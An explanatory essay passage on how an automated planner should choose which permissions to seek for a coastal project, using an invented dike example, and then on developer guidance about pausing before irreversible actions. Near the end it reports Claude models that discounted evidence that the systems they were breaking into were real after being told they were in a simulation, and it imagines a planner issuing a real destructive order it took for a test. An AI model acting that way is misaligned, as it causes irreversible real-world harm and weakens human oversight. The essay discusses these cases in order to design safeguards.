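In the invented bay, suppose the planner doesn't know whether it may stop the tide, cover the mudflat or bury the seabed offshore. The closing dike (A) is worth 10 and needs permission to stop the tide and cover the mudflat. The separate cells (B) are worth 8 and need permission only to cover the mudflat. The offshore island (C) is worth 6 and needs permission only to bury the seabed.

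| What the planner asks about | Largest regret that could remain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| The tide | 10 |
| The offshore seabed | 10 |
| The mudflat | 6 |
| The mudflat and the offshore seabed | 2 |
| All three | 0 |

If the planner can ask only one question, it should ask about the mudflat. If the answer is yes, it can build B and misses at most the 2 extra units from A. If the answer is no, it can build neither A nor B, and it misses at most the 6 units from C. Asking about the tide alone is useless, because even a yes would leave A blocked by the mudflat. The planner also has no reason to ask about the hundreds of features that none of its good plans would change, and skipping those questions saves the most time.

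A later paper by the same researchers (2020) covers a system that starts without a known safe plan. The system asks questions until it finds one or can show that none exists. A city with a failing sea wall could start in that position, because doing nothing would be unsafe.

The method measures regret in the planner's own score, which biases it toward the questions that do most to help the project. A planner with no variable for birds will never ask about them. The method also assumes that the person knows the right answer, but someone who approves covering the mudflat may believe, as the ministry did at Saemangeum, that the birds will move elsewhere.

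Signers therefore need a second kind of question, about the forecasts that decide the result. Under the earlier assumptions, A beats B only if more than half of the displaced birds find somewhere else to feed. A planner can calculate that threshold and ask the signer whether it is likely to be met, with evidence from places where people have counted displaced birds. An ornithologist can answer that specific question, whereas nobody can properly assess a request to approve 900 pages.

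### What developers ask of their models

AI companies have begun to include similar expectations in the documents that describe how their models should behave. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic asks its model Claude to be especially careful with potentially destructive actions when it works on its own. Anthropic reasons that stopping for human confirmation is generally most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action. Where it can, Claude should avoid needless delay by asking someone a question, or making its choices clear and reversible, while it continues other work.

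OpenAI's Model Spec is similar. In the 2025 version, OpenAI asked models to stay within an agreed scope, keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones, and check with the user when unsure whether a side effect was acceptable. OpenAI reorganized the document around five values in October 2026. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, subject to human oversight.

Both approaches would reduce the burden of approvals, because a model with good judgment could ask about the gap in the dike and not about each load of sand. But they rely on the model to recognize that a step is irreversible and that it will happen in the real world. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic found that Claude models told they were in a simulation discounted evidence that the systems they were breaking into were real.

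A planner using a digital model of a bay could make the same mistake, issuing a real order that it thought was a test while trucks waited at the actual gap. The decisive hold points should therefore work even if the planner is confused. The quarry could refuse to supply rock for the last section until the regulator sends it a release directly, and the crews could check that release themselves before tipping the first load.
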